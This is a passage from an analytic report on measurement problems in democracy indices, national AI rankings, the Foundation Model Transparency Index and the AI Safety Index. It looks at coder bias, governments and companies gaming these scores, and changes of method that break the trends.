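*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, 2024) used observable facts differently, to predict the scores in existing democracy indices, and then examined the trend in the predicted scores. These declined later and less than the scores in some of the original indices, and Freedom House's ratings matched the facts least closely. Two of the paper's four authors, Gerring and Pemstein, had also signed the defence of V-Dem, which makes the result more persuasive. But the method can miss a decline if leaders have learned to do more damage without changing the facts it uses.

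### Looking for pessimism in the ratings

Knutsen and colleagues searched V-Dem's data for signs that its coders had become more pessimistic. They reasoned that widespread pessimism should lower scores almost everywhere. But between 2012 and 2022, only 32 countries had a statistically clear decline, while 11 had a clear improvement and more than 100 had no clear change. This is good evidence against a large uniform shift in coders' standards. A small shift could still fit the data, because it would push slight declines past the threshold for significance and keep slight improvements below it.

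V-Dem's coders can revise their earlier answers, so the researchers also checked whether experts had lowered their scores for past years. Revisions were rare, at under 1.4%, and were not systematically pessimistic. But a false decline appears when experts score new years more strictly and leave the old scores unchanged. Applying the stricter standard to every year would have preserved the trend.

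Another check was whether countries' scores had begun to move together. The spread of one-year changes across countries had, if anything, grown. Lowering every country's score by the same amount would not change this spread, so the check can't detect a uniform shift. Such a shift would show in the average change, which Knutsen and colleagues describe as minuscule. But a shift of 0.005 a year would also look minuscule, and it would add up to 0.05 in a decade.

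They also found that expert coders disagreed more about recent years when judging whether elections were free and fair, but not when judging whether opposition parties had boycotted them. This suggests that broad questions are more susceptible to changes in judgement than narrow ones. But disagreement is a poor guide to bias, because coders who all become stricter together will still agree with each other.

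### An experiment with 334 coders

Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) surveyed V-Dem's expert coders for *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. About 20% of the experts, 334 people, completed the short survey in 2024. Of these, 88% thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and those who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about the country they knew best.

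To test whether experts' views of democracy in the world influenced their ratings of their own country, Marquardt and colleagues asked a random half of the experts about the world first. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), this group rated the trend in its own country at 0.31, against 0.35 for the others. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.11 to 0.02, so the difference could be zero. The researchers also asked about restaurant quality in the same country, a topic unrelated to democracy. On that question, the group asked about the world first was clearly more pessimistic, by 0.08. They conclude that the question about the world affected the experts' mood, but that this mood did not affect their judgements about democracy.

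The experiment makes a large immediate effect of this kind unlikely. With 334 people, it had an 87% chance of detecting a difference of 0.10 but only a 34% chance of detecting one of 0.05. It also gave the experts no new information. Both groups had already read about democratic decline for years, and changing the order of the questions could not undo any effect this had on their ratings.

Marquardt and colleagues then compared the survey answers with the ratings the experts had already given V-Dem. Among experts on the same country, those who saw a steeper global decline in democracy had recorded slightly worse changes since 2012. Going from the most pessimistic to the most optimistic view of the world was associated with a difference of 0.09 in the recorded change on the questions behind V-Dem's liberal democracy index, where a fall from the top of the scale to the bottom counts as −1.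 The researchers consider this difference too small to explain the reported decline.

But the decline is small too. These experts' ratings on the same questions had fallen by an average of only 0.03. Their average view of the world trend was 0.18, and a neutral view would be 0.5. If the relationship were entirely causal, giving them a neutral view would raise the change they recorded by 0.09 × (0.5 − 0.18), or about 0.03, which would cancel the fall. It is probably not entirely causal, since some experts may see decline in the country they know and assume the same of the world. A neutral view would also be mistaken if democracy has declined. Still, the study's results allow for more bias than its conclusion suggests.

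### Measuring the standard itself

A more direct test would be to have long-serving coders rate the same vignettes again every few years. The imaginary election in a vignette stays the same, so a lower rating would show that the coder's standard had become stricter. This test would miss experts who kept their standards but saw more reports of misconduct. In 2020, V-Dem began asking new experts to rate selected dates back to 1900 as well as recent years, which makes another comparison possible. Someone who rates 1990 and 2023 at the same time probably applies the same standard to both. If these new experts recorded a smaller decline than coders who had added one year at a time, changing standards would be a likely reason.

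Researchers can also use a statistical model that lets raters' standards change over time. Little and Meng cite Christopher Fariss, who did this for human rights ratings in 2014. He argued that monitors had become better at finding abuses, so experts who relied on their reports had become harsher. The model requires some measures that changing standards don't affect, and choosing them for democracy raises the argument over election statistics again.

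V-Dem's coders do not record the facts behind their scores, so nobody can check whether the same facts would have earned a higher score ten years ago. Seraphine Maerz, a researcher at the University of Melbourne, has outlined a pilot study with the 2026 dataset in which a language model would compile background information with references for each country, year and question, and coders would verify it. Later researchers could then compare how experts had scored similar events in different years, although an omission in the background information could mislead every coder at once.

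## National AI rankings: countries that set themselves a target rank

Unlike democracy ratings, which depend on experts whose standards may change, national AI rankings mostly count things that leave a public record, such as strategies, institutes, research papers and data centres. Anyone can check these counts, but a government that wants a better rank can also see which documents and bodies would earn it points, much as ministers could with Doing Business. In October 2024 Uzbekistan's president wrote a target rank into his country's AI strategy.

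### What each ranking counts

Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares at least nine indices and similar reports on AI. For its target rank, Uzbekistan chose the Government AI Readiness Index from the consultancy Oxford Insights. For the 2025 edition, Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) scored 195 countries on 69 indicators in six pillars: Policy Capacity, Governance, AI Infrastructure, Public Sector Adoption, Development and Diffusion, and Resilience. The previous edition covered 188 countries (Tashkent Times) and had 40 indicators in three equally weighted pillars (*Data Critique*, a university project page).

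Oxford Insights also changed the question. Earlier editions asked how ready a government was to use AI in public services, while the new one asks how far a government can "harness AI to benefit the public". Iida and colleagues say they made the change partly because the new question better suits how their audience wants to use the index. They have governments in mind, so the publisher redesigned the index partly to suit those it rates. The acknowledgements name no outside funder, and the firm's chief executive writes that the firm supports many governments in their work on AI. The firm also invites governments to submit evidence for the next edition. A government trying to climb the ranking will probably submit more, so its score could rise because the researchers know more about it, even if it has done nothing new.

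The Global AI Vibrancy Tool, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), measures the size and activity of national AI sectors. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes a version that covers 36 countries and has 42 indicators in eight pillars. The default weights reflect the research team's view of what matters most, but users can change them, according to Stanford HAI's *Global Vibrancy Tool*. AI Spectrum India's *India ranks third in Global AI Vibrancy Index* reports that the institute cut the scored indicators to 23, in seven pillars, for the 2025 edition. Outlook Business' *India Ranks Third Globally in Most Vibrant AI Hub* still gave the old figures of 42 and eight. If the institute did drop nearly half the indicators, India's rise from fourth to third may be partly due to the new method.

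The Global Index on Responsible AI concentrates on human rights. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues' *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), the second edition, covers 135 countries in five dimensions, including labour, safety and governments' own use of AI. Researchers in each country looked for official policies, evidence that governments had carried them out, and the work of civil society groups. The index deducts points for credible evidence that a government uses AI in ways that seriously threaten rights. Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry paid for most of the work. The first edition, in 2024, covered 138 countries in three dimensions, according to Aix-Marseille University's *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI) 2024*, so the two editions' overall scores are not directly comparable.

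In February 2025, researchers in Beijing published the *Global Index for AI Safety* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which scores 40 countries on how prepared they are for the risks of AI. Its six pillars include laws, research, international participation and national safety institutions. A Chinese national science programme and Beijing's science commission funded the work. The index is part of a wider project on AI governance that covered 14 countries in its first edition and 40 in its second (*AGILE Index 2025*, 2025).

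### Why the rankings disagree

| Country | Oxford Insights, 2025 edition (195 countries) | Stanford, 2024 edition (36 countries) | Beijing index, 2025 (40 countries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| China | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| United Arab Emirates | 19 | 5 | 19 |
| India | 27 | 4 | 15 |

China does best in rankings that count research. It came second in Stanford's ranking because of its AI publications, patents and citations, and Zeng and colleagues credit it with 9,521 papers on AI safety, slightly more than the United States. In the Oxford index it is second only to the United States on both AI Infrastructure and Development and Diffusion, but it scores 49 on Public Sector Adoption, the lowest of any country in the top 50. Iida and colleagues say they have little access to data on how China's government uses AI, and that the country's rank probably understates its capabilities.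 The low score may therefore reflect secrecy more than low adoption.

India's position depends heavily on whether countries are compared by totals or per person. Stanford's tool can do either, and India does better on totals because it has so many engineers and students. The Beijing researchers found only 784 Indian papers on AI safety and listed no Indian safety institute, law or technical framework, so India scored 27.5 out of 100. The United Arab Emirates has the second-highest Oxford score for Public Sector Adoption, at 97, but the Beijing researchers listed no safety institute, law or technical framework there either.

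The gap is even larger for Denmark, which is 11th of 195 in the Oxford index and 37th of 40 in the Beijing one, where it scores 19.1 against South Korea's 70.3. The Beijing researchers recorded whether each country had taken part in ten international activities on AI safety and military AI, such as summit declarations and expert dialogues. South Korea had taken part in seven and Denmark in none. The researchers also listed a safety institute, a law and a technical guide for South Korea, but none of these for Denmark.

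These rankings can disagree without any of them being wrong, because using AI well in public services and preparing for its dangers are different achievements. The choice of weights can also move a country several places within one index. A plain average of Oxford's six pillar scores would put Denmark fifth and China 12th. The published index ranks Denmark 11th and China eighth, so the firm must combine the pillars in some other way.

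### Points for founding an institute

An AI safety institute is a public body that studies and tests advanced AI systems for dangers. The *Global Index for AI Safety*, by Zeng and colleagues, devotes a whole pillar to such institutes. It counts South Korea's, which was ten weeks old when the index was published, and for France it counts an agreement between two public bodies that aimed to set up an evaluation centre. For Argentina it counts an "Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security", but the official announcement it cites concerns new tools against cybercrime and describes a police unit that uses AI, not a body that checks whether AI is safe.

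The unit may have made a large difference to Argentina's rank. The country came 13th with 27.9 points, just ahead of Italy and India, although it had taken part in none of the ten international activities and had no law or framework on the list. If the six pillars count equally and the unit earned full marks, it accounted for 16.7 of those points. Without them, Argentina would have had 11.2 and come last.

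The researchers also counted laws generously. Their entry for the United States is a 2015 Senate bill on cybersecurity, and they acknowledge that most of the laws they counted deal with cybersecurity and information security. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a later assessment of countries' readiness for advanced AI, also uses government founding documents as its evidence that a national safety institute exists, so an institute that was founded by decree but has no staff could presumably be counted.

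The Oxford index similarly rewards plans, though it also measures much else. Its Policy Capacity pillar covers a country's policy vision for AI, the resources behind it and international cooperation. Uzbekistan scores 80.5 on this pillar and Switzerland scores 39. But Switzerland is well ahead on AI Infrastructure (69 against 47) and on Development and Diffusion (61 against 44), which are closer to what most people would mean by being ready for AI.

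Adams and colleagues tried hardest to separate promises from action. Where a country had an active policy on a topic, they found evidence of implementation in 55% of cases, and in 45% of cases in developing countries. Fifty-five countries had a policy on children's rights and AI, but only 27 showed evidence of carrying it out, a gap that an index counting only policies would have missed. Evidence that a ministry has acted still doesn't show that children are safer. Adams and colleagues also concede that a government that seriously abuses AI could still score relatively well, because the penalty may not reflect how severe the abuse is.

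In a foreword to the report, Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, suggests that counting policies could do harm. He argues that once nearly every government can point to a commitment, the pressure to turn it into protection may fade. This would be a form of reactivity in which a good score makes further reform less likely. It is plausible, but the index has had only two editions, too few to test it.

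### Uzbekistan's climb

Uzbekistan set itself target ranks in *On the approval of the Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence*, a presidential resolution dated 14 October 2024. The resolution gives the country's rank in the Government AI Readiness Index as 87th and sets targets of 75th for 2026, 65th for 2028 and 50th for 2030. The action plan includes a separate task to improve the country's position in international AI rankings. Officials were to have foreign experts analyse the situation by May 2025 and to send proposals to the cabinet by September.

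The country passed its 2028 target in the 2025 edition.

| Edition | Uzbekistan | Kazakhstan |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 87 | 72 |
| 2024 | 70 | 76 |
| 2025 | 62 | 58 |

The office of the President of Uzbekistan attributed the country's 17-place rise in the 2024 edition to the new strategy and to a new AI centre under the digital ministry. The centre can hardly have contributed, because the action plan gave a deadline of March 2025 for submitting its founding documents to the cabinet. The strategy is a more likely cause. Tashkent Times noted that Uzbekistan was among the lower-middle-income countries that formalised their AI plans that year.

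Under the method of the time, publishing an AI strategy could have raised a country's total score by roughly 8.3 points. This assumes that one of four equal parts of the Government pillar depended only on whether a country had a strategy. Publishing one would then add 25 points to that pillar, which was one of three equal pillars. In the 2023 edition, Kazakhstan ranked 15 places above Uzbekistan with a lead of 4.8 points.

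The next rise, from 70th to 62nd, coincided with Oxford Insights' change of method, so the two ranks are not directly comparable. The President of Uzbekistan's *Priority tasks defined for the development of the artificial intelligence ecosystem* (2026) still adds the two rises together, attributes the 25-place gain to recent work, and repeats the goal of joining the top 50. Kazakhstan rose 18 places in the same edition, so the new method or a wider regional trend may explain part of Uzbekistan's gain. Kazakhstan is an imperfect comparison, however, because its government may also have had targets.

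Oxford Insights also published incorrect scores for the 2025 ranking in December 2025 and replaced them in January 2026, after newspapers had reported them. *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index* (Cruz, 2025) put the Philippines at 49th. The corrected table has it 43rd, a change of six places, which is almost as large as the seven-place improvement the newspaper had reported for the year. The correction also moved South Korea from eighth to fifth and Taiwan from 26th to 31st.

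Uzbekistan will probably find it harder to gain the remaining 12 places by publishing documents. Chile, in 50th place, leads it by 18 points on Resilience and 11 on AI Infrastructure, while Uzbekistan is already well ahead on Governance. In October 2025 Uzbekistan's president ordered ministries to move their databases to a single data centre and announced that AI would become part of the school computing curriculum, according to Kun.uz's *President Mirziyoyev sets goal for Uzbekistan to join top 50 AI nations* (2025). If these plans work, a higher rank would partly reflect better services and skills, and the target would have done some good.

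### Little evidence that money follows the rank

It is much harder to show that the government did any of this because of the index. The rank is one of ten targets in the President of Uzbekistan's resolution, and the others include targets for AI laboratories, trained specialists and the share of public services that use AI. The resolution also grants the digital ministry an interest-free loan of $50 million for AI, but doesn't tie the loan to the rank. A government that wanted a larger AI industry might have adopted almost the same plan without any ranking. The separate task on rankings is the clearest sign of the index's influence, though it required only analysis and proposals.

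Uzbekistan also aims for a place in the top 30 of the United Nations' index of online government, according to the President of Uzbekistan's *Artificial intelligence and digitalization priorities reviewed* (2026). It is unclear how many other governments have written a target AI rank into law or strategy.

There is no good evidence so far that donors or investors allocate money by AI rank, as the Millennium Challenge Corporation did with corruption scores. AI4D's *Global Index on Responsible AI* describes the index's first edition as an important reference for shaping AI governance worldwide, but AI4D funds the index, so this is weak evidence of its influence.

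The ranks influence how others describe a country. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, presents the 17-place rise as a sign of significant progress in its online entry on Uzbekistan's strategy. If publishing the strategy caused much of that rise, the OECD is partly treating the strategy's publication as evidence of its success. A researcher who relied on the entry when scoring Uzbekistan for another index would repeat the error in that index.

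## The Foundation Model Transparency Index: disclosure made for the index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, launched in October 2023 by researchers from Stanford, MIT and Princeton, scores developers of foundation models on how much information they publish. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other AI products. In a national AI ranking, a country can gain points by publishing a strategy even if little else changes. The index seems less prone to this problem because it measures disclosure itself. A developer that publishes the amount of electricity it used to train a model has become more transparent, even if it did so only for the score.

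The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024, then fell to about 41 in December 2025. Companies published much more in 2024, and some published less in 2025. But the researchers also changed how they collected information, which companies they scored and, in 2025, most of the indicators. These changes to the index explain some of the rise and most of the fall.

### A hundred yes-or-no indicators

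A company's score is the number of indicators it satisfies out of 100. About a third of the indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, another third cover the model itself, and the rest cover how people get access to it and use it. The researchers give points for disclosure rather than good conduct, whereas the AI Safety Index grades companies on how they handle risk. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a company that reveals it doesn't pay its workers a living wage still gets the point. On some indicators, a company can also get the point by explaining why it won't disclose the information.

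Two researchers independently score every company on every indicator. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The researchers then send each company its provisional scores, which it can contest or supplement with more information. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that this stage raised scores by an average of 9.7 points in 2025. Companies therefore gained almost a quarter of the final average after seeing their provisional scores.

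| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Who compiled the information | Average | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Original 100 | Researchers | 37 | 12 and 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Original 100 | Companies | 58 | 33 and 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | Companies (7) and researchers (6) | 41 | 14 and 95 |

### Why the average rose

For the first edition, the researchers searched company websites and ran a fixed set of Google searches. For the second, they asked 19 companies to report on all 100 indicators, and 14 agreed. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) kept the same indicators and scoring standard, so easier questions can't explain the rise in scores.

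Changes in which companies took part explain little of the rise in the average score. The eight companies in both editions gained 19 points on average, while the overall average rose by 21. The other two points or so came mainly from the departure of Cohere and Inflection, which declined to take part again and had a lower average score in 2023 than the other eight.

New disclosure added 14.2 points to the average score, as companies released information on an average of 16.6 indicators that had not been public before. Without those points, the 2024 average would have been about 44, seven points above the first edition's. Changes in which companies were scored account for about two of the seven. The other five probably come from information that the first search missed, information that companies published between the two editions, and better documentation for newer models.

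Three companies were scored on the same model both times, so a change of model can't explain their gains. OpenAI gained one point for GPT-4, and Meta gained six for Llama 2. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, went from 25 to 75 for Jurassic-2. About half of those 75 points came from new information, which leaves roughly 37 for information that was already public. The researchers had awarded only 25 a few months earlier, so AI21 seems to have gained about 12 points because it knew where its own documents were or had recently published more.

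Even a careful search can miss a lot. In 2025 the researchers had an AI agent search for information on six companies alongside their own search. The agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and missed information that they had found on an average of eight. Whether missing such information makes a score wrong depends on what transparency means. Kevin Klyman, one of the index's lead researchers, argued in 2023 that if a rigorous search found nothing, the company had not been transparent. On that view, a company becomes more transparent by pointing readers to an obscure document, even if it publishes no new facts.

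About two thirds of the rise therefore came from information that was new to the public, but its value varied. AI21 Labs and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the carbon emissions from training their models. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated content because the tool was inaccurate. The score for data labour, meaning the work of people who create or label training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because several companies said they used no outside workers. Among the other 11 companies, the score was 36%. Of the companies that acknowledged using outside workers, only Stability AI disclosed their wages.

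Each company also chose which of its models to submit for scoring. Bommasani and colleagues asked for the flagship, but they acknowledge that they couldn't check whether they got it and that a company might have picked its most transparent model instead. That would be gaming, since the public would learn nothing more about the company's most important model.

### Why the average fell

Stanford HAI announced the third edition under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The announcement mentions that the criteria had changed, but the fall in the average was easier to pass on. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) cited the drop from 58 to 40 as evidence that companies disclosed less. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) also put the drop in its headline, though it warned readers to interpret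 it with care because the criteria were new.

Changes in which companies were scored account for about 11 of the 17 points by which the overall average fell from 2024 to 2025. The average for the nine companies scored in both years fell by only about six points, from 55.3 to 49.2. The five companies that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, so their departure lowered the overall average by 2.6 points. The four newcomers (DeepSeek and Alibaba from China, and xAI and Midjourney from the United States) averaged only 21.5, which lowered it by another 8.5.

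The newcomers' low scores are informative about the industry, but they can't show that it became more secretive, because the 2024 average covered only companies that volunteered. The researchers invited xAI to take part that year but left it out when it did not submit a report. In 2025, only seven of the 23 companies they approached agreed to write reports, and the researchers scored six of the others anyway. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the results page of the Stanford centre that helped create the index, reports that participation fell from 74% to 30%.

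| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Who compiled the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
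| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Researchers |

Even the six-point fall among the nine companies has several causes. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. The average score of the other seven, which wrote reports in both years, fell only from 56.0 to 54.1, because large gains by IBM and Writer offset most of the losses by the other five.

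The new indicators probably lowered scores too. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained the model to have. A company also has to publish the code and prompts for a test to claim that outsiders can reproduce it. One new indicator requires developers to measure how much the training data overlaps with the questions used to test the model, and no company satisfied it.

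Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies now need to name only their five largest sources of each kind of data, instead of all of them. If another company holds the information, a developer can get the point by saying so and naming that company. The new set was probably harder overall, but measuring by how much would require scoring the same disclosures under both sets.

The researchers had good reasons for the revision. By 2024 companies were scoring 89% on the capabilities indicators, so those indicators did little to distinguish one company from another. Wan and colleagues write that the value of an index depends on repeating it to reveal trends, which gave them a reason to keep the old questions. They accepted a break in the series to get more useful answers, so the publisher effect did not stop them from improving the method. The publisher effect may still help explain why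 the announcement led with a trend that ran across the break.

### What companies stopped disclosing

The nine indicators that did not change give better evidence about companies' conduct. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its source of computing power for GPT-4 but named no provider for its later model o3. AI21 Labs said it had trained Jurassic-2 on 1.2 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, but gave no figure for its successor, Jamba 1.6. Amazon described how it numbered and replaced versions of its older Titan models but said it did not publish this for the newer Nova models.

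Stricter marking can't explain these changes, because the companies withheld facts about new models that they had published about older ones. Disclosure declined in places, though these examples don't show how often. Some companies also became more open during the 2025 process. Wan and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that 11 of 16 companies had published nothing about how they met their White House commitments to protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Eight of the 13 companies in the 2025 index disclosed how they protect model weights, some for the first time because of the index.

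Companies' falls in score reflect their conduct to different degrees. The evidence that conduct contributed is fairly convincing for Meta, which lost points in all three parts of the index even though it wrote its own report both times. Meta had published a technical report for Llama 2 but did not publish one for Llama 4. It also faced the same new indicators as IBM and Writer, which gained points. These indicators may have suited companies that sell to businesses better than they suited Meta, but that seems unlikely to explain a 29-point fall.

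Mistral's larger fall is harder to interpret because three things changed at once. The researchers scored the company in 2024 on Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, whose weights it kept private. They also compiled its second report themselves and used new indicators. The switch to a closed model did reduce openness, but nobody can tell how many of the 37 lost points were due to it. Amazon's two-point loss is equally hard to interpret, since the company may have disclosed more and been marked more strictly.

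AI21's scores of 25, 75 and 66 don't form a simple trend either. Most of its first gain came from writing a report, and its latest score uses new indicators and covers a new model. AI21 also gained 19 of its 66 points after seeing its provisional scores, a larger gain at that stage than any other company made. Anthropic's scores provide a rough check on the long-term trend because the researchers compiled its information in both 2023 and 2025. Its score rose by ten points between those editions, although the AI agent helped with the second search.

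### Companies that answer, and companies in the middle

In 2025, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and those that did not averaged 25. Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports satisfied 4.6 of these on average, and the others satisfied 3.5. The companies that declined to write reports were therefore somewhat less open anyway, but this gap was proportionally much smaller than the gap in total scores, so writing a report seems to account for a good part of the difference in total scores.

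IBM, which scored 95, is the clearest case of disclosure made for the index. The researchers supplied an example of a satisfactory answer for each indicator, and almost all of IBM's disclosures followed the example's format. The answers were still informative. IBM disclosed, for instance, that its model had cost about $10 million and how it had divided the money between data, experiments and training. It was also the only company in the index to let outside parties examine its training data.

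Commercial incentives probably also matter. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and IBM advertises its models as trustworthy. In 2024 some developers told the researchers they were taking part because customers had asked about transparency. But developers facing copyright lawsuits have a reason to withhold information about their training data, and Google said that figures on computing power could reveal trade secrets.

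The index appears to have a limited influence on the large American developers. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body for AI safety called the Frontier Model Forum, scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. That put them behind the three leaders but well ahead of the lowest scorers. Wan and colleagues suggest that such companies want to avoid a very low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

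Earlier scores fit this explanation. The five companies' scores ranged from 12 to 54 in 2023, from 41 to 60 in 2024 and from 31 to 46 in 2025. Amazon, which came last in the first edition, gained 29 points in the second. But similar companies may get similar scores without watching their rank. All five have large legal and policy teams, which makes it easier to publish usage rules, and all have competitors who would like to know how they train their models. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

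### Claims of influence on the law

Wan and colleagues also claim that policymakers incorporated the 2023 index into the transparency requirements of the European Union's AI Act and into the Foundation Model Transparency Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress. The index and these measures cover some of the same subjects, but this is weak evidence of influence because the European Parliament's negotiating position already included requirements to disclose some of the same information when the index launched in October 2023. Stronger evidence would be a requirement that legislators added after the launch and that closely matches one of the index's indicators, or a drafter's account of using the index.

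The AI Act also differs from the index in who receives the information. The index counts only what companies tell the public. Bommasani and colleagues explain that the Act provides for disclosure to governments and to businesses that build on a model, and Wan and colleagues acknowledge that it requires little public disclosure from developers. One important exception is that developers must publish a summary of training data. The American bill is a weaker example of influence, since introducing a bill doesn't oblige anyone to disclose anything.

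The influence of EU regulation on the index is easier to establish. Wan and colleagues aligned their 2025 indicators with the EU's template for training-data summaries, and Rishi Bommasani, who helps to lead the index, also helped write the EU's code of practice for these models. Wan and colleagues expect the legal duty to raise scores from 2026 onwards. If it does, a higher average will partly reflect compliance with European law, and readers could easily mistake that compliance for a response to the ranking.

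### Do companies change because someone scored them?

Companies rarely explain why they change their practices, so Bommasani and colleagues looked to research on earlier public assessments. They describe Kogen's 2022 study of the Ranking Digital Rights index, which in 2018 ranked 26 large technology and telecommunications companies by their policies on privacy and freedom of expression. Kogen read Ranking Digital Rights' internal documents and interviewed people including representatives of 11 companies and 14 civil society groups. She concluded that the index had clearly influenced companies and that such indices can be useful to social movements.

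Unlike scores alone, interviews can reveal how an index changed a decision inside a company. But they depend on what people remember and are willing to say, and both the companies and the campaigners may have reasons to call the index influential. Interviews also cannot show what the companies would have done without it.

A 2019 study by Raji and Buolamwini comes closer to answering that question because it included companies that had not been named before. As Bommasani and colleagues summarise it, an earlier audit by Buolamwini and Gebru had found that face-recognition systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii performed much worse for some demographic groups than for others. Raji and Buolamwini retested these systems a year later, along with systems from Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first audit had reduced their gaps considerably, while Amazon and Kairos had gaps about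 as large as those the first audit had found.

This suggests that naming the companies made a difference, since general progress in face recognition should have helped all five. But the comparison group was only two companies, Amazon and Kairos, and nobody had measured their systems a year earlier, so they might have started with even larger gaps and improved too. The named companies might also have concentrated on the kinds of images in the audit, in which case the results would overstate how much better their systems worked on other images.

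Bommasani and colleagues made a similar comparison with their own index and got a different result. In 2024 the eight companies they had scored before averaged about 58, and the six new ones averaged 57.5. If public criticism in 2023 had been the main reason for the rise, the first group should have been well ahead. The request for a report, which both groups received, seems a more likely cause. But all six newcomers had volunteered, and they could have studied the published indicators and their competitors' scores before replying, so the first ranking may have influenced them too.

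## The AI Safety Index: grades for AI companies and what feeds them

A company can earn points in the Foundation Model Transparency Index by disclosing bad practice, so a high score there is weak evidence of safety. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is meant to measure safety itself. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies and campaigns for stricter AI rules. For the index, seven outside experts read evidence about nine AI companies and grade each one from A+ to F. In the July 2026 edition, its fourth, Anthropic came first with a C+ and three companies failed.

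There is good reason to use experts, because counting documents can't show whether a safety plan would work. But experts' standards can change, as may have happened with democracy ratings, and much of the evidence these experts read comes from other scorecards. The index also gives companies credit for two things that involve the institute itself.

### From 37 indicators to one grade

The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators in six domains:

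- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon.
- Current Harms (nine) covers results on public safety benchmarks, privacy, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (four) covers the documents in which companies explain which risks would make them add safeguards or stop.
- Existential Safety (four) covers plans for keeping control of systems that match or exceed human abilities.
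- Governance and Accountability (four) covers legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers technical disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on new laws.

Reviewers graded only the domains that matched their expertise, and gave each company one letter per domain. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. Suppose three reviewers give a company a B, a C+ and a C for one domain. On the usual American scale these count as 3.0, 2.3 and 2.0, so the domain score is their average, 2.43. The overall score is the average of the six domain scores, so each domain counts for a sixth of it, whether it has four indicators or ten.

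| Company | December 2025 grade | July 2026 grade | July 2026 score | Letter nearest to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D- |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | F |

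The July grades fit a rule of rounding down to the nearest letter. Anthropic's 2.66 is a C+ because a B- starts at 2.7. Rounding to the closest letter instead would give Anthropic a B- and leave Mistral as the only company that failed. Two of the edition's most quotable results therefore depend on the rounding rule, namely that no company did better than a C+ and that three failed. The institute also printed two different grades for OpenAI's 2.28, a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

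Such small differences matter because the institute publishes no margin of error. If four reviewers graded each domain, OpenAI would have kept its C+ if two of them had graded it one step higher in a single domain. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba is almost certainly meaningless. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how much the reviewers disagreed, though they can for V-Dem's coders.

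### Four editions and a moving average

The institute began the series in 2024 and now publishes two editions a year. It has tried to keep the latest editions comparable. The July 2026 edition has 37 indicators, 35 of them from the December 2025 edition. The two new ones, under Current Harms, cover major safety incidents and military use. The panel stayed largely the same, though Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, joined it.

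*AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's announcement of the December edition, listed eight companies. Mistral joined them in July. Among the eight, Meta's grade rose, four grades fell and three stayed the same.

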